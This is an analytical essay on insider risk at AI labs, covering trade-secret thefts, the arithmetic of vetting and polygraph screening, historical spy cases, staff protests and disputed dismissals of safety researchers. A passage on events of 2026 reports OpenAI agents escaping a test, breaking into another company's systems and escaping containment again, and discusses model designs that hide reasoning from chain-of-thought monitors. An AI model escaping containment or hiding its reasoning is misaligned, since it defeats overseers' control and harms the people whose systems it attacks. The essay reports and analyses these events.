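| Ding, Google | Chip and data-centre designs | A start-up of his own | About 19 months | Convicted of trade-secret theft; both sides appealing |
| Alfozan, OpenAI | Executives' conversations | Disputed | Two days for the device found; perhaps three weeks of recording | Pleaded not guilty; awaiting trial |
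| Li, xAI | Confidential files | A job at a competitor | 17 days | Civil allegations |
| Former OpenAI employee | Company files | A move to Apple | Not public | OpenAI's allegation |
| ByteDance intern | A training project | Reportedly a grievance | Not public | Dismissed and sued |
| Grok's instructions, May 2025 | The chatbot's answers | Apparently political | Hours | xAI named nobody |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Use of a restricted model | Unknown | Not public | Reported access through a contractor |

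Career or business plans are the most likely motive in three of the seven cases. No one has shown that any of the insiders wanted to cause mass harm, as the leaders of Aum Shinrikyo did. This is mildly reassuring about specialists' intentions, but it does not make their access safe. An ambitious engineer might sell a model to a buyer with worse intentions without asking what it was for. Ding planned to build supercomputing software for customers that, according to the indictment, included Chinese government agencies.

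The list is also more likely to include theft of trade secrets than misuse of an internal model. Companies sue over trade secrets because they can win damages or stop a former employee from helping a competitor, and a missing file gives them evidence. Misuse of a model may leave no such evidence, and an employer might never connect a cyberattack with its own staff. The public record contains no catastrophic misuse, but this is weaker evidence that none has happened than it would be for, say, large thefts of files by departing engineers.

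Some workplace disputes are hard to classify. OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers is contested, for example, and the dismissal alone is not enough reason to count them as thieves.

Ding had worked at Google for three years before his first upload, and Alfozan had been at OpenAI for more than a year before he allegedly planted the recorder. Both cases fit Martin and Mercer's finding that most known insiders became harmful only after joining, though two cases are too few to establish a pattern.

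The cases also call for different defences. RAND's limit on the data that can leave a system would delay the theft of a large model for years, but 2,000 pages of text would fit easily within a monthly allowance of one gigabyte. Sweeping for hidden devices protects conversations but not files. Requiring a second person's approval could have prevented the change to Grok if xAI had made that step impossible to bypass.

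### Why nobody can calculate a rate

Nobody knows the number of betrayals or the total years that specialists have worked, so we cannot divide the first by the second to estimate *p*, the yearly chance that a given specialist betrays an employer.

The labs do not publish how many of their staff have sensitive access, and their headcounts are only a rough guide. Ding did not work on AI models, so a rate of insider incidents that includes his case should also include the years worked by thousands of other engineers who look after Google's data centres. It would have to include contractors' years too, if a contractor gave strangers access to Mythos Preview.

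The number of betrayals is even less certain. Some insiders are never caught, and companies do not publicise every case they discover. ByteDance confirmed the intern's sabotage about two months after dismissing him, and only once rumours had spread. In early 2023 an outside hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system. The New York Times reported more than a year later that the company had told its staff but not the public or the FBI. Companies have at least as much reason to keep quiet about a disloyal employee as about an outside hacker.

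Recent cases may also not be public yet. If a typical theft took 19 months to discover, as Ding's did, most of those that began after April 2025 would still be undiscovered at the end of November 2026. The labs grew very quickly in that period, and the public record so far contains little about the people who joined.

A simple formula shows how much these gaps matter. Let *k* be the number of known betrayals, *N* the total years worked by people with sensitive access, and *s* the share of betrayals that become public. Then:

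*p* = *k* / (*N* × *s*)

Suppose three cases count. If people have worked a total of 50,000 person-years with sensitive access and 80% of betrayals become public, *p* is 0.0075% a year. If they have worked only 10,000 person-years and 10% of betrayals become public, *p* is 0.3% a year, which is 40 times as high. For a lab where 1,000 people have sensitive access, the chance of at least one betrayal in a year would be 7% under the first set of assumptions and 95% under the second. Both sets are guesses, and neither can be ruled out from the public record.

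No employee is known to have stolen a leading model's weights, but that does not show that the risk is low either. Suppose that people able to copy such weights have worked a combined 2,000 years, and that any theft would have become public. If each person had a 0.15% chance of stealing the weights in a given year, there would still be a 5% chance (0.9985^2000) of seeing no thefts. A rate that high is therefore only just compatible with the record, but at a lab where 50 people can copy the weights, it would mean a 7% chance of a theft every year. To rule out rates that matter, the labs would need many more years without a theft, and outsiders would need to know that the labs were reporting honestly.

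Labs could provide better figures by reporting confidentially to a regulator how many people can copy weights and how many incidents they investigate each year. The regulator could then publish totals without naming anyone. Companies would have less reason to hide an incident if the public could not connect it with them. The totals would still miss thieves nobody had caught, but they would replace guesses about two of the three numbers in the formula.

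### Labs are hiring people to catch spies

Labs are already hiring for counterintelligence despite the limited statistics. Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, tracks this hiring. Its count for Anthropic rose from 9 in 2024 to 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026, and its count for OpenAI rose from 9 in 2025 to 22 in 2026. These numbers are small, and Anthropic's count grew less than fourfold while its total staff grew more than fivefold. The counts also depend on how Revelio Labs classifies jobs, since someone who investigates disloyal employees may have a title that does not mention counterintelligence.

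Ding's case suggests what experienced investigators could do. Google had records of his uploads, and a search for his name could have revealed a connection with a Chinese company. In April 2023, while he was still copying files, investors heard that he was Rongshu's chief technology officer. After Google caught him uploading files to a second account, it accepted his signed statement and took three more weeks to discover the first account. An experienced investigator would probably have searched his earlier activity at once.

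More investigators would also mean more monitoring of employees who have done nothing wrong. Many engineers have friends at other companies, relatives abroad or ideas for a start-up, and most of them will never steal a file. Investigators who treated these facts as suspicious would waste most of their time and might drive good people away.

Executives need protection too, because they know a company's plans and negotiate with governments. Whoever hid the recorder at OpenAI put it in the room where its leaders met. According to reports at the time, a foreign agency also targeted Nvidia's chief executive, who briefly resigned in November. Being targeted is not evidence of disloyalty, but a disloyal chief executive would be harder to investigate than any engineer.

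## Whether vetting finds the people who betray trust

Vetting looks for a few disloyal people among thousands of loyal ones. Its success depends partly on the base rate, which is how common disloyalty is among the people being vetted. If disloyalty is very rare, even a fairly accurate test will mostly flag innocent people.

### The arithmetic of rare spies

A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while someone answers questions, and an examiner infers whether the person is lying. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) gives the example of an agency testing 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. The agency can choose how suspicious a result must be before someone fails.

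| Setting | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Innocent people who fail | Spies among those who fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | about 1 in 200 |
| Flag few innocent people | 2 | 8 | 39 | about 1 in 20 |

The second setting classifies more than 99.5% of the employees correctly, but an agency that passed everyone without testing them would classify 99.9% correctly.

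Let *b* be the base rate, *s* the share of spies who fail the test and *f* the share of innocent people who fail it. The chance that someone who fails is a spy is:

*bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

In the first setting, *b* is 0.1%, *s* is 80% and *f* is 16%, so the chance is 0.5%. If one employee in ten were a spy, the chance would be 36% with the same test.

The example assumes a more accurate polygraph than the National Research Council thought anyone could expect. In all 57 studies that the council used to measure accuracy, examiners asked about specific incidents, usually mock crimes. Someone who has just taken part in a mock theft knows what to lie about, but an employee asked whether they have ever revealed a secret may not be sure of the truthful answer. Spies can also practise ways of beating the test. The council called the evidence as a whole "scanty and scientifically weak", and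 the National Academies' *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2002), a summary of the findings, describes the test as a "blunt instrument".

Doctors often follow a positive screening test with a more accurate one, but the council found no such test for spies. Suppose an agency had a second test that was as accurate as the polygraph at the first setting, with errors independent of the polygraph's. Of the 1,606 people who failed the polygraph, about 6 spies and 256 innocent people would fail again. The agency would have about 40 innocent suspects for every spy, and it would have missed four of the ten spies.

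Congress told the Department of Energy to consider the council's findings when it revised its polygraph programme, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009). The CIA and some other agencies still use the test for screening. American law bars most private employers from doing so, but the same arithmetic applies to background checks and software alerts. If 0.1% of Anthropic's 5,300 employees were disloyal, a check as accurate as the first setting would flag about four of them, along with almost 850 loyal employees.

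### What is known about American spies

The largest public study of Americans who spied against their own country is *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), from the Pentagon's Defense Personnel and Security Research Center. It covers 209 people who committed espionage or related offences. When they began, 138 held a security clearance, and 95 of those had access to Top Secret information. Another 62 had no clearance, and the status of the remaining nine is unknown.

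Vetting had also failed in some of the 62 cases. In 22 of them, the offender relied on an accomplice who had, or had once had, access to secrets. Twelve other offenders used secrets they remembered or had kept after losing their own access.

Money was the sole or main motive for 102 of the 209. Loyalty to another country or cause came first for 52 and disgruntlement for 27. Coercion was the main motive for only five, all of whom began spying before 1980. Investigators therefore have good reason to ask about money and foreign ties, but money trouble and foreign ties are also common among loyal people. Herbig found reports of debt trouble in 33% of the cases. If 10% of loyal employees have similar trouble, a debt check on 10,000 people, 10 of them spies, would flag about three spies and 999 loyal employees.

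It is harder to say how many decided to spy only after they were hired, because intentions seldom leave a record. *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019), a later study from the same centre, and *The Psychology of Espionage* (Charney, 2014) both support Martin and Mercer's view that most insiders turn harmful only after joining. About half of Herbig's most recent group, who began spying in 1990 or later, were at least 40 when they started, so many of them must have been working for years by then.

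This limits what a check at hiring can do. Suppose one betrayer in ten joins with a plan already formed. Turning away all these people would lower *p*, the yearly chance that a given employee betrays the lab, by 10%. To halve *p*, as the earlier example assumed, vetters would also have to turn away 44% of the people who will betray the lab but have not yet thought of doing so.

### Four people who had clearances

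Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985, more than 20 years after joining the agency. At least ten of the CIA's Soviet sources died as a result. He passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991. His Soviet handlers had advised him to sleep well, relax and be friendly to the examiner. He paid cash for a $540,000 house on a salary below $70,000. A colleague reported his spending in 1989, but the CIA was slow to follow up and at first believed the money came from his wife's family. The FBI arrested him in February 1994. His polygraph results may have reassured investigators. The National Research Council later warned that too much faith in the polygraph could lead agencies to relax other precautions.

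Ana Montes had already agreed to work for Cuba when the Defense Intelligence Agency hired her in 1985. Marta Velazquez, a fellow student at Johns Hopkins University, had recruited her. In March 1985 the two traveled to Cuba through Madrid and Prague, using false passports. Herbig reports that their training there included practice polygraphs. Montes became the agency's top analyst on Cuba and passed on secrets for about 17 years, until her arrest in September 2001. She acted from political conviction and took almost no money, so a check of her finances would have found little. Hers is the only one of the four cases in which a plan to spy already existed at hiring, when vetting could have found it.

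Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency, gave journalists a large collection of secret documents in 2013 because he believed the agency's mass surveillance was wrong. Officials later said that his most recent background investigation had failed to verify his account of an earlier security violation. Even a thorough investigation might not have predicted the leak, since, as far as the public record shows, he was not in debt or working for a foreign power when he obtained his clearance.

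People also disagree about whether his case was a failure of vetting. His supporters regard him as a whistleblower, and in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the mass collection of Americans' phone records, which he had revealed, went beyond what Congress had authorised. Critics say that many of the documents had nothing to do with Americans' privacy, and that he fled abroad and settled in Russia. Herbig classes leaks as a type of espionage, so her count includes both people who wanted to inform the public and people who sold secrets.

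Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, shared top-secret information with friends on the chat platform Discord, apparently to impress them. He pleaded guilty and received a 15-year sentence. Members of his unit had noticed him looking for intelligence he did not need for his job. According to *Air Force Inspector General Releases Report on Discord Leaks* (Benjamin, 2023), the inspector general blamed their intentional failure to report their concerns fully, as well as a poor security culture.

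The investigation found no evidence that Jack Teixeira's supervisors knew he was sharing secrets, Stars and Stripes (2023) reports. They had, however, seen a warning sign. The Air National Guard disciplined 15 people, from sergeants to colonels, and removed the head of the intelligence wing from command, according to MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members in wake of Discord intel leak* (2023).

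### Loyal people whom officials treated as risks

In December 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission suspended Robert Oppenheimer's clearance. The charges concerned his communist friends and relatives, a false story he had told security officers in 1943 about an approach on behalf of the Soviet Union, and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. The commission had known about most of his communist connections when it cleared him in 1947.

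At Oppenheimer's hearing in 1954, his lawyers could not see some of the evidence, and the FBI had been listening to his conversations with them. The board of three called him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, and the Atomic Energy Commission upheld the result by four votes to one. His false story gave a strict adjudicator some reason for doubt, but no reliable evidence shows that he spied. In December 2022, 55 years after his death, the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, annulled the decision because the commission had broken its own rules. His case suggests that officials can use the clearance process to silence an adviser whose advice they dislike.

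Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California and worked on secret projects for the US military during the Second World War. In 1950 he lost his clearance because officials believed he had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s. He denied it, and nobody proved it. When he tried to leave for China, the government held him in the United States for five years because of what he knew, then let him go in 1955 during talks over American prisoners.

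Qian later led China's missile programme. Dan Kimball, a former secretary of the navy, called the United States' treatment of Qian the stupidest thing the country had ever done. China also had Soviet help and other able engineers, so it would probably have built missiles without him, though more slowly. If Qian was loyal in 1950, officials gave up a leading expert to avoid a small risk of losing secrets.

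Agencies have sometimes treated a whole group as a risk. From 1953, federal rules allowed them to exclude gay people from sensitive work, partly for fear of blackmail, and the government did not formally stop denying clearances for homosexuality until 1995. Fischer's *Espionage by the Numbers* reviewed 148 American spies up to 1998 and found no case in which homosexuality was known to have been a significant factor.

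In November 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative to prosecute economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets for China. Prosecutors won some serious cases, including one against a Chinese intelligence officer who had tried to steal aviation technology. But many of the academics they charged were accused of hiding links with Chinese institutions, not of spying. A judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee in 2021, and prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2022. The department ended the programme the following month and acknowledged that it had created a perception of bias.

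Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities and reported in 2023 that 61% had thought about leaving the country. They also found that more such scientists left after the initiative began. The pandemic, visa restrictions and better-funded Chinese universities could explain part of the increase, and thinking about leaving is much easier than leaving.

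An investigator learns very little about a particular researcher from the fact that they were born abroad. The Cato Institute (2021), a libertarian think tank, identified 1,485 people who spied on American soil from 1990 to 2019, for a state or a business. Supporters of closer scrutiny can point out that about 60% of them were foreign-born, a much larger share than in the population. But that is 890 people over 30 years, when the country had roughly 20 to 45 million foreign-born residents, or about one known spy per million foreign-born residents a year. The rate must be higher among those with access to valuable secrets, but still too low to single out a particular researcher.

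### What a count of caught spies leaves out

Defenders of vetting object that lists of spies with clearances include only vetting's failures. Suppose 20 would-be spies consider applying to an agency. The questionnaire deters eight, investigators reject six, and the other six get in. A historian would find six spies, all with clearances, and might conclude that vetting was useless, even though it had kept out 14 of the 20.

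Glenn Shriver's case gives some support to this argument. Chinese intelligence officers paid the young American $70,000 and encouraged him to apply for jobs that would give him access to secrets. He applied to the CIA, hid his Chinese contacts during the screening, and went to prison without getting the job. It isn't clear from the public record whether the screening exposed him or the CIA already suspected him.

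Even a poor test may deter people who believe it works. The National Research Council thought polygraphs probably had some value in deterring security violations, discouraging unsuitable applicants and getting people to admit what they had done. Background checks can also screen out obvious risks, such as an applicant with a recent conviction for fraud. Clearance holders must report foreign contacts and certain concerns about colleagues, so a person who hides such things can lose access before anyone proves a more serious offence. A count of caught spies leaves out all these benefits. Deterrence may work less well, however, on someone like Montes, whose handlers had prepared her for the polygraph.

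Known betrayals by people with clearances are rare. Of the 67 people in Herbig's most recent group, 37 held a clearance when their betrayals began. If about four million people were eligible for access throughout those 26 years, as in 2019, there was one known betrayal a year for every 2.8 million people. Even if 99% of betrayals remained secret, *p* would be below 0.004%, far lower than the 0.1% in the earlier examples for AI labs.

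Vetting may explain only part of this low rate. Most people with clearances never handle anything that a foreign government would pay much for, and many would have been loyal without an investigation. To measure the effect of vetting, researchers would need a similar group with the same access but no vetting, which no government is likely to allow. The historical record therefore neither confirms nor rules out the assumption that vetting halves *p*.

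### Watching for change after hiring

The evidence favours continuous vetting after hiring over a single investigation. Jaros and colleagues studied 83 people convicted of removing Defense Department material between 1985 and 2017. Most stole for less than two years, so a review every five or ten years would often have come too late to catch them.

But automated checks can find only what someone has recorded. They might have picked up Ames's sudden wealth, though they would have found much less on Montes, Snowden or Teixeira, who did not act for money.

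Researchers also disagree about how useful the traditional warning signs are. Fischer found known drug or alcohol abuse in more than 42% of the earlier cases, but Jaros and colleagues found that the official disqualifying factors for alcohol, drugs and finances were among the least common in theirs. The two studies cover different periods and use different definitions, which may explain part of the gap. The most common factors in the later study included foreign ties and mishandling protected information. Mishandling information is almost the same as the offence, so it is a useful warning only if someone notices it early.

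In 32 of the 83 cases, somebody had noticed worrying or changed behaviour before the arrest, and nearly a quarter of the offenders had talked about their activities to someone who was neither a handler nor an accomplice. Jaros and colleagues concluded that behavioural signs gave employers more to act on than the criteria for granting a clearance. Tips made up 28% of the known methods of detection in Herbig's cases, though officials keep many such details secret.

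These figures do not include how many loyal employees behave the same way. Suppose that colleagues notice something worrying in 39% of betrayers, as in the 83 cases, and in 2% of everyone else. Among 10,000 employees with 10 betrayers, they would notice about four betrayers and 200 loyal people. If colleagues reported everything they noticed, about one report in 50 would concern a betrayer, four times the rate for the sensitive polygraph.

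Colleagues often do not report warning signs. Teixeira's colleagues held back, and people who worked with the anthrax researcher Bruce Ivins saw him deteriorate without reporting it. A person may hesitate to end a friend's career over heavy drinking or odd remarks, particularly when the friend is very probably innocent. Employers can make reporting easier by treating most reports as a reason to offer help or temporarily limit access. Jaros and colleagues recommend training managers to calm conflicts when they discipline staff, and studying how to bring people back to work after a demotion or suspension. Such help might prevent some betrayals by people with money troubles or a grievance, and it does less harm to the many who would never have betrayed anyone.

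A lab that asks staff to report disgruntled colleagues will also receive reports about people who criticise its leaders. An engineer who keeps complaining that a model is unsafe may seem angry and disloyal to a manager who wants to release it. The lab could reduce this danger by having someone outside the manager's chain of command assess any report about the engineer, and by giving the engineer a separate way to raise the safety concern.

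## What AI staff have done when they objected

Specialists can act as a safeguard only if they object, and people are poor judges of whether they would. In *To defy or not to defy* (2012), Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange asked 138 students in Amsterdam how they would respond to an unethical request. Almost two-thirds said they would report it. When an experimenter made the request to 149 other students at the same university, 9% reported it and 77% complied.

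### Predicted and actual behaviour

Each participant met a stern, formally dressed experimenter who asked for the names of a few fellow students. He then said that he and a colleague had kept six people in Rome isolated, unable to see or hear anything. All six had panicked, and some had hallucinated. Two had asked to stop, but the researchers had refused because stopping would have spoiled the data.

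The experimenter said he wanted to repeat the study on students, and asked the participant to write an enthusiastic message persuading the friends they had named to take part, without mentioning the harm. He also said a university committee was still deciding whether to approve the study. The participant then spent seven minutes alone in a room with the committee's forms and a mailbox, and could use them to report the experimenter anonymously.

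| Response | Predicted for themselves | Predicted for the average student | What participants did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey | 3.6% | 18.8% | 76.5% |
| Refuse without reporting | 31.9% | 43.9% | 14.1% |
| Report | 64.5% | 37.3% | 9.4% |

Nine of the 14 people who reported the experimenter had first written the message. The 21 who refused without reporting seemed to lose interest in everything else after deciding, and did not look into the forms or the mailbox. They did not involve their friends, but the committee learned nothing from them. A specialist who quietly turns down an assignment may leave colleagues and regulators similarly uninformed.

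Personality tests did not distinguish the people who obeyed from those who refused or reported. The study was too small to detect modest differences, but it gives labs no reason to think they could select future whistleblowers with a questionnaire.

The participants were mostly about 20 years old and spent 40 minutes with a stranger. They had nothing to lose by reporting him, whereas an AI engineer might lose a job and valuable shares. But an engineer understands the subject, can talk to colleagues and usually has more than a few minutes to decide. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people overestimate their courage than of how many specialists would speak up. Even a 9.4% rate would be useful in an AI lab. If ten people took part in wrongdoing and each independently had that chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be about 63%.

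### Google's work for the Pentagon

In 2017 Google began work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The following year about 4,000 employees signed a petition against the work and several resigned, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026). Google said its part was for "non-offensive purposes", but it decided not to renew the contract and pledged not to make weapons.

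The protest changed what Google did but did not stop Maven. Palantir, a data-analysis company, and other contractors took over, and in 2024 the US Army awarded Palantir a $480 million contract for Maven software. The Straits Times' *Google allows Pentagon to use its AI in classified military work*, a Bloomberg report, calls the project "the heart of how America makes war". The objection that an employer can replace staff who refuse also applies to companies, since a government can replace a company that refuses.

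Google dropped its weapons pledge in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who had told researchers in 2019 to vote with their feet, co-wrote the blog post explaining the change. The post cited global competition for AI leadership as a reason. By December, Google's Gemini chatbot was available to all US defence personnel.

On 27 April 2026 more than 600 Google employees, including more than 20 directors and vice presidents, asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified military work. They wrote, "We feel that our proximity to this technology creates a responsibility", as quoted in Daily Sabah's *Google workers urge CEO to refuse AI use in Pentagon classified work*. They argued that Google's representatives could not know how the military used Google's models on classified projects. If they were right, specialists at Google could not notice or report misuse on those projects.

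Google signed a classified deal with the Pentagon the same day. According to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*, the contract allows "any lawful government purpose". It says the system is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI thinks these two uses would not breach the contract, because the wording only shows that they are unwelcome. Google also agreed to help adjust its safety filters at the government's request.

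The company replied that it was giving the Pentagon access to its commercial models on standard terms, with no custom development, and called this a responsible way to support national security. Many people would add that an elected government, rather than a company's engineers, should decide how a country defends itself.

The employees who objected had less leverage in 2026 than in 2018, partly because they were a smaller share of the company. The share who signed fell from nearly 5% to about 0.3%, while the workforce of Google's parent grew from about 85,000 in early 2018 to more than 180,000 by 2025. Many of the later signatories worked at Google DeepMind, so the share among AI specialists must have been higher. Refusing had also become riskier for Google. OpenAI and xAI already had classified contracts, and the Pentagon had shut Anthropic out in February after the company demanded guarantees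 against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. More than 900 Google employees had backed Anthropic's position at the time.

Several people then left. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, describes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* how he tried to stop the deal from inside the company, including over lunch with Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. A Google director resigned in June (Collins, 2026, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). In October the BBC spoke to several workers who had resigned from DeepMind or were preparing to, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Nothing suggests that these departures have changed the contract.

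In another case, an internal review may have achieved more. Google entered a $100 million Pentagon competition to build swarms of voice-controlled autonomous drones. Its submission was one of those selected, but the company then withdrew. It officially cited a lack of resources, but records that Bloomberg saw show that the decision followed an ethics review. If the review was the real reason, specialists or managers ended Google's part in a weapons project without a petition, and the public learned of it only because somebody showed the records to a journalist.

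### The employees who brought back OpenAI's chief executive

The largest staff revolt at an AI lab helped to overturn a decision by the board responsible for overseeing the lab. A non-profit board controlled OpenAI so that it could overrule the company's commercial interests. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to resign unless he returned and the board stepped down. He was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, reportedly played a key role in removing Altman but later supported his return, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*.

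The staff had understandable reasons. The board gave them almost no explanation, and the company seemed about to collapse. Many also expected to sell shares at a high price. OpenAI later hired a law firm, which concluded that trust between Altman and the board had broken down, but that his conduct had not required his removal. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said that he had repeatedly withheld information from the board.

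OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not make the dismissal last. The same could happen at Anthropic, where a trust can elect a majority of the board. If that board dismissed a popular chief executive, staff could threaten to leave.

The revolt succeeded partly because about nine in ten employees joined it, so OpenAI could not have replaced them in time. Microsoft had offered jobs to everyone who left, which removed much of the personal risk, and investors wanted Altman back too. Employees who object to a profitable product can rarely expect such support.

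### Warnings from current and former staff

OpenAI used to ask departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, risked nearly $2 million by refusing in 2024. His refusal helped to free many former colleagues to speak, but OpenAI backed down only after press coverage that May.

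The *Right to Warn* letter, which Kokotajlo also signed, appeared in June, too late to have caused that change. Its signatories asked labs to let employees raise concerns anonymously, and California later required the largest labs to do so. But state legislators were already considering an AI safety bill when the letter appeared, and nobody knows how much it influenced them.

In July 2026 staff from several labs signed another letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to slow AI development. In a post quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Jasmine Wang, then a researcher at OpenAI, counted 1,386 signatures, including her own, and guessed that this was 8–10% of all employees at the leading labs. Her guess implies that the labs had about 14,000 to 17,000 employees, if every signatory worked at one. Those who did not sign may have disagreed, been afraid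 or never seen the letter.

That month a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, escaped from a test and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, another AI company. Twenty House Democrats later wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months earlier that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move fast to ship the models on time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, notes that the Democrats took this from The New York Times. If the account is right, the executives had the power to act on the warning but kept to their schedule.

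METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated the attack and published its findings in late August. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, read the report and resigned days later, warning publicly that some AI researchers believed their products could wipe out humanity. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, soon called for a slowdown across the industry, and Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*.

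The timing suggests that Coxon's resignation mattered, but the attack, METR's report and the July letter all came before it. His warning may have worked partly because METR had just published evidence for it. The executives' agreement was not binding. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models, but only after its agents had escaped containment several more times. A Republican objection blocked an AI safety bill in the Senate, as Belmore (2026) reports in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*.

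David Robinson, a senior member of OpenAI's Safety Systems team, resigned in late September. He wrote in The Atlantic that the company's "unimpeded optimism" had made things dangerous, Geo News (2026) reports. Within days, OpenAI cancelled the launch of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. The company also had its own tests and a series of incidents to consider, so outsiders cannot tell whether his resignation affected the decision.

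### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, around the end of September 2026. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times carried as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

The dispute concerns the chain of thought, the working notes that many AI models write while solving a problem. Researchers read these notes for signs that a model is misbehaving, and OpenAI used them to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. In 2025 Korbak and Balesni jointly led a paper urging developers to preserve researchers' ability to do this. The following summer all three worried that new model designs would do more of their reasoning where researchers couldn't read it. Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a proposal that companies avoid such designs, and he discussed it with a board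 member and a senior executive.

On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but showed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist called the report "confused", and the company began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of the three had used disappearing messages on the app Signal to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research who had helped METR with its investigation. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

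OpenAI says the three researchers it dismissed broke "clear policies" on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), its research leaders said they had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. They also said the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and had championed the researchers' work. A spokeswoman said Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. A lab has good reason to guard a model's design, which staff can memorise.

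The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. Korbak says OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says he had permission to speak to Greenblatt and removed company secrets from the proposal before sharing it.

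Wang says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. By her account, reported by Financial Express, the company had given her that access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked. She says she then opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive at once. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, so its reason for dismissing her is unclear.

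OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner says he was dismissed for telling the board that OpenAI's security was too weak, but the company denies that this was the reason. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive who had opposed a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her dismissal was unrelated to her objections. This pattern is a reason to examine each case closely, but it doesn't prove retaliation, because several critics may also have broken the company's rules.

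Korbak says former colleagues now tell him they are afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns. No independent survey has tested this, and a dismissed employee has an interest in making the claim. Still, staff may become more cautious even if OpenAI was right, because they don't know which rule the three broke. In the earlier example of 100 people who each have a 2% chance of reporting a wrong, if fear halved each person's chance, the chance of at least one report would fall from 87% to 63%.

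Clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations could limit the damage. According to thezvi, the researchers asked OpenAI to set out such rules. In October Anthropic announced that it would give METR's staff access similar to an employee's. It told its employees to share information with them, except in certain categories such as model designs. OpenAI said it agreed with the researchers' recommendations and would continue to embed outside assessors. It has also run a pilot with METR and Redwood, though METR says OpenAI redacted some of the findings METR could share.

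### What an independent body would need to see

An investigator could regard each of the researchers' known actions as a breach of security or as part of their safety work.

| Action | Case for a breach | Case for legitimate work | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balesni shared a proposal with Greenblatt | It could have revealed secret designs | He says he had permission and removed the secrets | The document and the permission |
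| Korbak used Signal to contact Greenblatt | He could have been hiding what he shared | He worked with METR's investigators as part of his job | Surviving messages and the rules for contact with METR |
| Wang opened an executive's email | She had no need to read it | She says it was a mistake and that she reported it | Access logs and her requests to remove the access |

The body would also need to see the evidence that OpenAI has not made public, and compare the article in The Information with what each researcher knew. It should ask who started the investigation, what they knew about the researchers' criticisms, and whether OpenAI had dismissed other people for the same conduct. If dozens of employees used Signal for work but only outspoken critics lost their jobs, the official explanation would look weak. The explanation would look much stronger if one of the three had described a secret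 design to an outsider without permission, even with a good motive.

The disappearing messages prove little unless we know how common they are. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a particular employee is leaking, and that 90% of leakers use such messages. If 60% of innocent employees also use them, finding them raises the chance to only 14%. If only 5% of innocent employees do, it rises to 67%. Korbak calls the practice a basic security precaution throughout Silicon Valley, and an independent body could check how common it was among his colleagues.

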